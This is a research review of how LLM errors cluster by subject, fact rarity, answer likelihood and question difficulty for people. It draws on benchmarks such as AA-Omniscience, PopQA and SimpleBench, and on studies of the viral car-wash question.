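The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, designed a benchmark to measure how reliable models' knowledge is in different fields. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe using OpenAI's GPT-5 to write, filter and revise 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

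The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, as does one that declines every question.

When the benchmark was released in November 2025, models from different laboratories led in different domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

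The leading model changed from domain to domain, which suggests that models have different strengths and weaknesses, but the top models were very close. Claude 4.1 Opus led overall with an index of 4.8, and GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were slightly above 0. Claude got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong, so with an average of 1,000 questions per domain, its index in any one domain has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Some of the changes of leader could therefore be due to chance. A model can also move up by declining more of the questions it would have got wrong, without knowing any more about the subject.

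The published results don't show whether any one model errs equally often in all six domains. Jackson and colleagues give accuracy figures for the whole benchmark, but their scores by domain appear only in a normalised chart, which colours each model by where it falls between the best and worst models in that domain. A model could be green in law with 60% of its answers wrong and red in health with 40% wrong, if most models did worse on the law questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, still has a normalised chart, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

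Outsiders also can't easily work out the missing figures. Artificial Analysis has released 600 of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that these are too few for reliable results by domain or topic. An average topic has about 14 public questions, so at 36% accuracy the standard error is 13 percentage points.

Difficulty filters are another problem. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) went further and rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer.

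A filter like this can erase differences in error rates between subjects. Suppose a model gets 5% of law questions and 50% of chemistry questions wrong. If the test's designers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will score close to zero in both subjects. A different model will get some of the remaining questions right, but the filter will still have removed a larger share of easy questions from law (95% of all law questions) than from chemistry (50%). Similar scores across subjects on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that errors are spread evenly in ordinary use.

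The number of questions per subject also varies widely in Phan and colleagues' benchmark. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 text-only questions in mathematics and 64 in engineering. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points in mathematics and 6.3 in engineering.

### Weak subjects or hard questions

A difference between subjects that is too large to be chance may still come from the questions rather than the model's knowledge. All 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored highest in electric power and lowest in metallurgy. The models may all know less metallurgy because they learned from similar texts, or the metallurgy questions may have been harder.

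Part of the gap comes from the mix of questions. Models did worst on recall questions that asked for a specific value reported in a source. These made up 43% of the recall questions in metallurgy but only 8% in electric power. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the results so that every sector had the same mix of question types, metallurgy trailed the other sectors by an average of 5.4 points, down from 9.1.

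LLMs also seem to be weak on exact figures in general knowledge. In the English-language results of *Beg to Differ* (2025), Llama 4 Scout got 91.9% right in geography but 58.0% in "global facts", an MMLU subject that includes statistics on poverty in different countries. For someone checking an LLM's work, a precise number might therefore be a better sign of a possible error than the subject is. Accuracy may also depend on how much people have written about a subject. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o was more accurate in areas of linguistics with more online coverage.

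The format of the questions can have the same effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 57.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6% in electronics, while all the models tested scored 80–87% in subjects such as algorithm design and advanced databases. But every electronics question included a figure, compared with 3 of the 39 questions on data structures and algorithm design. The models may have understood electronics but misread the diagrams.

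Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found that the reference answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly would have lost marks on those 16. If answer keys are wrong more often in physics than in history, scores will understate models' ability in physics more than in history.

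Matching the questions for difficulty would solve much of this, but people disagree about what is difficult. A lawyer finds contract law easier than a metallurgist does. One fair design would have specialists at the same career stage answer questions in their own fields, then compare the model's error rate with theirs in each field. Hendrycks and colleagues made a rough attempt at this for MMLU. They used the 95th-percentile human score where exam results existed, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and educated guesses elsewhere. They estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% over the whole benchmark.

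A simpler method is to give two models the same questions. If one subject's questions are harder, both models should find them harder, so a large difference in the models' profiles must come from the models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives multiple-choice results that allow this comparison:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 | Difference |
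|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,058 | 81.9% | 52.2% | 29.7 points |
| Artificial intelligence | 964 | 81.7% | 33.2% | 48.5 points |
| Medicine | 646 | 76.9% | 44.3% | 32.6 points |

GPT-5.4 did equally well in biology and artificial intelligence, while the older Llama 3.3 did 19 points worse in artificial intelligence. That contrast is nearly seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Harder questions alone don't explain Llama 3.3's drop, because GPT-5.4 did not have one. Artificial intelligence changes quickly, and Llama 3.3 may have learned from texts that were already out of date. However, this method shows only how two models differ, so it will miss a weakness that both have in the same subject for the same reason.

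Someone deciding which answers to check has less need to distinguish between the two explanations. If an engineer's questions about metallurgy are harder than her questions about electric power, she should expect more errors in metallurgy whether or not the model knows less about it. She needs error rates for the questions she and her colleagues ask, which an expert could estimate by checking the answers to a random sample of them.

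If the true error rates were those of GPT-6-sol in electric power and metallurgy, she would have to check about 130 answers in each subject before the expected difference reached two standard errors. An ordinary user is unlikely to check that many. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated sessions in which a model answered 50 questions spread over 20 subjects and received feedback that was sometimes wrong or missing. It then compared several statistical methods of estimating the model's accuracy in each subject from that feedback. For 14 of the 18 models, the most accurate method was to use the overall average for every subject. With GPT-5.5, that average was off by 20 points per subject, while a standard estimate made separately for each subject was off by 40.

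## Errors that cluster by rarity and wording

Errors can be spread evenly across subjects and still fall mostly on obscure questions. Researchers have found that LLMs make more errors on facts that few training documents mention and on answers that need unusual wording.

### Facts that training data rarely mention

LLMs learn facts from text, which mentions some things far more often than others. In the 3.6 billion tokens of training text that *LMEnt* (2025) describes, about 993,000 people, places and other entities have exactly one hyperlink pointing to them, and only 13,000 have more than 1,000 links.

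*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document had to mention Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

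The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators answered similar questions best when the facts were rarest. The annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this is not much evidence about human memory, but it does suggest that the questions were no more difficult. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents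 affects accuracy directly.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose so slowly with size that Kandpal and colleagues' trend line implied a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to do well on them, compared with BLOOM-176B's 176 billion. Knowledge of obscure facts increases with size regularly enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses obscure questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret.

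Using a different collection of training text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Models from different developers are therefore likely to make errors on the same facts.

Users can't normally count training documents, but they can look up how popular a subject is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Its benchmark, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. The best version of GPT-3 tested got 19% right on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Two smaller models, with 20 billion and 6 billion parameters, got 16% and 15%. The larger models' advantage came mostly from popular subjects.

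Popularity was a much weaker predictor of accuracy for questions about which country something is in. A model can often guess the country from the name alone. Popularity was a better predictor for facts that are harder to guess, such as who wrote a book. Even so, the correlation between popularity and GPT-3's accuracy was only about 0.4 at its highest, so many answers about popular subjects were wrong and some about obscure ones were right.

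Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a Wikipedia passage only when a question's subject was below a certain popularity. It improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Looking up every question would have been worse, because misleading passages sometimes led the model to wrong answers about popular subjects when it would have been right unaided. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that some widely used retrieval systems are themselves worse at finding passages about rare entities.

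### Rare facts in more recent models

The same pattern appears in newer models. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in at least 51 training documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they tested whether a model that gets a fact wrong has failed to store it or has stored it but failed to recall it. To test storage, they had each model complete the passage leading up to a fact, or asked a question straight after the passage. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the passage. They asked each question eight times and counted a fact as recalled only if most of the gradable answers to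 all four questions were right.

The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the pages. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

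Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the rare facts but often failed to recall them. Without thinking, it stored and recalled about 84% of the popular facts (0.995 × 0.846) and 60% of the rare ones (0.945 × 0.633), so it failed on about 16% and 40% respectively. Its error rate on a single question would probably be lower, since it had to pass all four questions about each fact.

Thinking reduced the gap in recall between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. But among stored facts, recall failed 2.4 times as often for rare facts as for popular ones without thinking, and about four times as often with it. Thinking makes errors less common, but the remaining errors are more concentrated on rare facts.

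Calderon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent things. A model may never have stored a fact that appears only in a parish newsletter.

Comparing rare and common facts within one subject helps show whether errors cluster by topic. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write at length about rivers, natural disasters and cars, then checked the individual claims. GPT-5's factuality scores were between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 for the rarest. A smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.39 to 0.15 on rivers and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but hardly changed on cars. There was no clear bias towards particular parts of the world, and popularity was a better guide to factuality than subject or region.

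Scores like these may exaggerate the effect, because claims about obscure things are harder to verify. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, following links outwards from a starting subject. The share of claims that checkers could confirm fell from 94% one link away to 56% six links away. But very few claims were demonstrably false. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, web searches confirmed 57.6% of claims, contradicted 0.6% and left 41.8% unverified. *LLMpedia* concludes that GPT-5-mini was not making more false claims about obscure subjects. That may be right, but nobody knows how many of the unverified claims were false.

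However, *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that a smaller share of GPT-5.4's statements were correct for the most popular entities than for the least popular (62% compared with 69%). The study assessed models' statements on 600 entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4 did cover more of the known facts about the most popular entities (47% compared with 34%). Llama 4 Scout's results barely depended on popularity.

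These results can be reconciled with those from question answering. A model that writes freely can leave out a fact it fails to recall, so rarity may lead to omissions instead of errors. If a user asks for that fact directly, the model has to answer or decline. Rarity is therefore a better warning sign of errors in answers to specific questions than in general descriptions.

### Why facts seen once lead to errors

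*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on rare facts. Its argument starts from the older problem of estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be something new.

Suppose a small training set contains 20 sentences, each reporting one fact about somebody's lunch. Four facts appear six, five, three and two times, and another four appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next sentence will report a new fact as the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of sentences. Here the estimate is 4/20, or 20%.

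This works because, if one of the 20 sentences is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the other 19 only if it appeared once in the full set. That is true of four of the 20 sentences.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers fit an LLM to predict text. A model that predicts these lunch reports well must give unseen facts a total probability of about 20%, because they make up about 20% of future reports. But the training data does not show which of the unseen lunches happened. Plausible lunches that nobody ate far outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. As a result, about one in five lunch reports the model writes will be false.

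Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this for large training sets. With at least 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ S − M − 300F/H − 7/√n

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. M measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and F/H is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Suppose S is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, n is a million, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. The formula then gives a minimum of 19.3%. It gives no useful minimum for the 20 lunch reports, because 7/√20 is greater than 1.

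Calibration usually means a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In this proof, it means the probability a model gives a statement matches how often such statements occur in real text. For example, if the model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of one in a million, those statements should together make up about a thousandth of the text.

The proof relies on several other simplifying assumptions:

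- Each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and everything in the training data is true.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.
- The world doesn't change, the documents are independent samples from it, and the model writes without a prompt.

The third assumption fails for people with predictable habits. If someone has eaten soup on every recorded Monday, a model can make a good guess about next Monday.

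For the same reason, the result applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the 1977 release of *The Shining* as an example. No rule implies that date, so a model has to learn it from text that mentions it. But a model that has learned how numbers work can determine that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that can be worked out this way.

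They also show that the formula applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all lunch reports contain a fact that appears only once, about half of a calibrated model's lunch reports will be false. A published article usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' CVs, so the minimum error rate for references to articles should be close to zero. LLMs do invent references, which this result does not explain. A model may lack the capacity to store every reference. The theory thus predicts that error rates depend on how often facts of a given type appear just once, and a single subject may contain several types.

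Kalai and Vempala do not claim that false statements are inevitable. Further training can reduce them by making a model less calibrated in their sense, although training that rewards guessing can encourage them. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the effect of reducing calibration in a controlled setting, by deliberately miscalibrating models to put more probability on well-learned facts. The models produced fewer false statements.

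The results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest a second way that rarity causes errors. The model had stored most of the rare facts but could not always recall them from a bare question. Kalai and Vempala's argument is about facts missing from the training data, so it doesn't predict this. A developer might fix the recall problem with better training or more thinking, but neither would give a model facts that were never recorded.

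### Likely and unlikely answers

LLMs do worse on some tasks when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, even though these tasks require no knowledge of obscure facts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this from how developers train LLMs. They argued that a system trained to predict likely text should lean towards likely text even when the task has a single correct answer.

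One of their tests used shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, for example, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding is mechanical, so it should make no difference whether the message is sensible. But GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. Other tasks gave similar results:

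| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encoding a message in a shift cipher | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

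How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from text encoded with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

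Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. An answer's probability is proportional to how well it fits the question multiplied by how likely it was beforehand. If a model could apply the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and it wouldn't matter how likely the answers were beforehand. But suppose the model is imperfect, and the right answer fits only ten times as well as a particular wrong one. If the two are equally common as text, the right answer gets 10/11 of the probability between them, or 91%. If the wrong one is 100 times as common, the right answer gets 10/110, or 9%.

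Many such errors will probably resemble the wrong answer about the apocalypse, a fluent English sentence with nothing in it to alert a reader who couldn't see the original. A reader is more likely to notice an error that produces nonsense.

McCoy and colleagues later repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. They report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that the model did much better overall but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

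o1-preview had less trouble with rare versions of a task. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. Scores that high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. If a test is too easy for a model, the model's errors may therefore look unrelated to how common the task is.

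Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o with English words and random nonsense words. With a shift of three, it decoded all 25 English texts correctly but only 28% of the nonsense ones. When asked to write out a table of which letter replaced which before answering, it almost always got the table right but could still fail to follow it. With this method, only 2% of its final answers on English texts with a shift of nine were completely correct.

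Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how certain English words look in common ciphers. A general tendency to produce likely text would lead to much the same results. Names are another clue, because the rest of a sentence rarely reveals what a name must be. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of its ciphers.

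All of these models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in today's models is uncertain. As McCoy and colleagues suggest, a model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the message.

Recall can also depend on the direction of a question. If a text states that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse question would be "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

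By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from ordinary rephrasing in any of 104 statistical tests, which compared questions that stuck closely to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions. The tests looked at the overall distribution of scores for each style, so individual answers could still have changed with the wording.

### The same mistake again and again

An LLM may also repeat a particular mistake across many tasks, much as a pupil with a subtraction bug does. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, developed a method called PALLA that finds such mistakes and writes a short program, or filter, to detect each one. It works as follows:

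1. A model produces a batch of outputs, such as 50 short computer programs.
2. An automatic checker separates the valid outputs from the invalid ones. For programs, this is a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.
3. PALLA groups the invalid outputs by the type of error the checker reports.
4. A second LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, looks at each group alongside valid outputs and writes filters that should recognise the error.
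5. PALLA tests every filter. A filter has to catch invalid outputs from its group while rejecting almost no valid ones. If it fails, GPT-5.4-mini gets the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The filters can then stop the first model partway through an output that is going wrong and make it try again. Kim and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, because blocking one kind of error can make others more common.

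The study tested five small open models on four tasks. In one task, writing functions in MLIR, a language used in building compilers, Qwen2.5-7B often called an operation named "torch.aten.softmax", which does not exist. A filter that looked for this and two similar names caught 35% of the model's errors. The three most active filters together caught 51.7%, and all 20 caught 74.2%. If each filter had caught an equal share with no overlap, any three would have caught only about 11%.

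The results varied a great deal between tasks and models:

| Task | Model | Errors caught by the three most active filters | Errors caught by all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 74.2% |
| MLIR functions | Llama3.1-8B | 22.0% | 49.2% |
| Summaries without private data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.5% | 95.3% |
| TypeScript programs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.2% | 99.3% |
| TypeScript programs | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 71.3% |
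| TypeScript programs | Gemma3-12B | 0.0% | 4.0% |

In the last row, 95% of Gemma3-12B's programs in TypeScript, a common programming language, were valid, which left only 25 invalid ones to learn from. Catching 4% of those means catching one. The errors may have had patterns that would show up only in a much larger sample. In general, the fewer errors a model makes, the longer it takes to find out what those errors have in common.

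Filters made for one model did not always work on others. In MLIR, a model's own filters caught 69.4% of its errors on average, but only 24.4% of other models' errors. Filters for summaries transferred better, because all five models tended to leak people's names in similar phrases.

These experiments provide little evidence about factual errors. Most of the errors were faults of form that a compiler or another automatic check could detect, such as an undefined operation or an attempt to change a constant. PALLA would have counted a program as valid even if it compiled but calculated the wrong tax bill. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Kim and colleagues do show that a model's errors within one narrow task can be highly repetitive, which its overall score for that task would not reveal.

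### Topics that mix common and rare facts

Most subjects contain both common and rare facts. Chemistry includes the formula for water as well as the melting point of a compound that one laboratory made in 1974. Suppose a model has an error rate of c on common facts and o on obscure ones, whatever the subject. If a share s_k of the questions on topic k are about obscure facts, the topic's error rate is

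r_k = c + s_k(o − c)

Topics then differ only because they have different shares of obscure questions. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of popular facts and 40% of rare ones. If we use those rates for c and o, and 40% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions are obscure, the model will get 25.6% of history and 28% of chemistry wrong. This 2.4-point gap between the subjects is a tenth of the 24-point gap between common and obscure facts within each subject.

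A tester would need about 2,700 questions in each subject for a gap of 2.4 points to reach two standard errors. About 26 questions of each kind would be enough for the gap between common and obscure facts.

Subject labels are more useful when the mix of questions differs greatly between subjects. In the industrial benchmark, for example, metallurgy had many more questions about specific reported values than electric power did. But the mix also depends on who is asking. A tourist's questions about rivers are mostly about the Nile and the Danube, while a hydrologist may ask about tributaries that few people have written about. The hydrologist should expect more wrong answers, even though both are asking about geography.

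## Mistakes on questions people find easy

It is not very strange that LLMs struggle with obscure questions, since people do too. Schneier and Sanders were more worried about errors on questions that nobody finds hard, such as what goats eat. The strongest version of their point is that a system can solve difficult problems and still fail trivial ones. If so, we can't assume that a system that answers hard questions well will also answer easy ones sensibly.

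In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this combination "jagged intelligence". Bhatia (2026) explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* that the term suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do. An LLM will succeed at some tasks that people find hard and fail at some that they find easy. People's abilities are uneven too, as the children who answer "yolk" show, but the claim is that an LLM's are much more uneven.

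### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question of this kind spread on social media. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

Opper, a company that sells access to LLMs, asked 53 models ten times each whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five models gave the right answer, to drive, every time, 15 gave it on some runs and 33 never did. In total, 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were right. GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times. The usual reasons given for walking were that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel.

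Some right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. In an earlier single run, a model called Sonar correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but wrongly recommended walking.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. Some of the other 28.5% may have answered without reading carefully, but the result is a reason not to guess how easy people find a question.

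IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* quotes a scientist who says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results fit this only in part. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice. However, Opper used each provider's default settings, so some of the larger models may have done little thinking.

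How often a model works out that the car has to be there also depends heavily on the instructions that come with the question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version, with 20 trials for each set of instructions. With no instructions, it was never right. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with those instructions alone, but in at most 30% of trials when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

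Results for newer models are patchy. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive in its only run in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*. There seem to be no published results on this question for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. A right answer from one of them would not be strong evidence, because the question is now famous and the answer may well be in the training data.

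### Tests built from similar questions

Less famous questions make a better test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described. In one type, somebody wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, and in another, somebody wants to pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each task also contains numbers, such as distances or prices, that could prompt a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't carry on with the task.

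Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time. Eight of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues kept tasks that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it solved too easily, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Models sometimes mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues retested such cases with four models, asking directly about the problem, and the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. That is plausible, but the retest covered only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem. Models might have done worse on cases where they hadn't mentioned it.

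Every task in this benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The car wash question has a similar flaw, since a model that always recommends driving gets it right. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions to address this. In one version of each pair, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting answer, and in the other, a small change removes the constraint. For example, a person has to drive to the car wash to clean a car, but can walk there to buy a gift card. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version.

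The table shows how often models ignored a constraint that applied, and how often they acted on one that didn't.

| | Ignored a real constraint | Acted on an absent one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Average of ten models | 6% | 22% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a perfect score on a test made only of questions like the original. Across both versions, the ten models were wrong about 14% of the time and the raters about 7%. The true gap is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions, which makes the raters' error rate look lower than it is. Even so, the models made more errors than people on questions that people find easy, though they got the large majority right.

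The pairs also cast doubt on some apparent remedies. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether a task is feasible raised its score substantially. But their benchmark contains no feasible tasks, so it can't show whether the model also starts objecting to reasonable requests. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it acted on constraints that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often and got no better at noticing real ones. They tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart.

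SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning, has scores covering a longer period. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick. Its creators meant the questions to be fairly easy for people and hard for the models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The early scores below come from the benchmark's website, the June 2026 score comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the latest two come from Tabbit, a site that collects benchmark results.

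| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |

The leading models have therefore caught up with people on this test, but it is too early to say they have overtaken people. Nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all, so their average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even before allowing for differences between them. That is nearly as large as the gap between their average and Claude Fable 5.1's score.

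### Error rates at each level of difficulty

Collections of trick questions show that LLMs can fail easy questions. To find out whether LLMs make more errors as questions get harder for people, researchers need questions that range from easy to hard, with a measure of how hard people find each one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) used such questions to test 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM family.

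They used five kinds of task. For each, they looked for a measurable feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in an addition. They then converted each feature to a common scale from 0 to 100, showing what percentage of average people the participants expected to answer the question wrongly.

| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected to fail |
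|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| Geography | How little known a city is | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Science | Human ratings | Say what shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Transforming text | Length of text and amount of editing | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

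These are expectations, not measured failure rates, and most of the participants were not experts. The scale also suggests that people don't find many of these questions trivial. For example, participants expected more than a third of people to fail the addition problem in the table.

Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 different wordings and found that models were generally right less often on questions that are harder for people. This contradicts the claim that LLM errors are unrelated to how hard people find a question. A user who expects more errors on harder questions will usually be right.

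Zhou and colleagues found almost no model with a level of difficulty below which it was reliable. The one exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model answered 60% of even the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed at "Add 3913 and 92".

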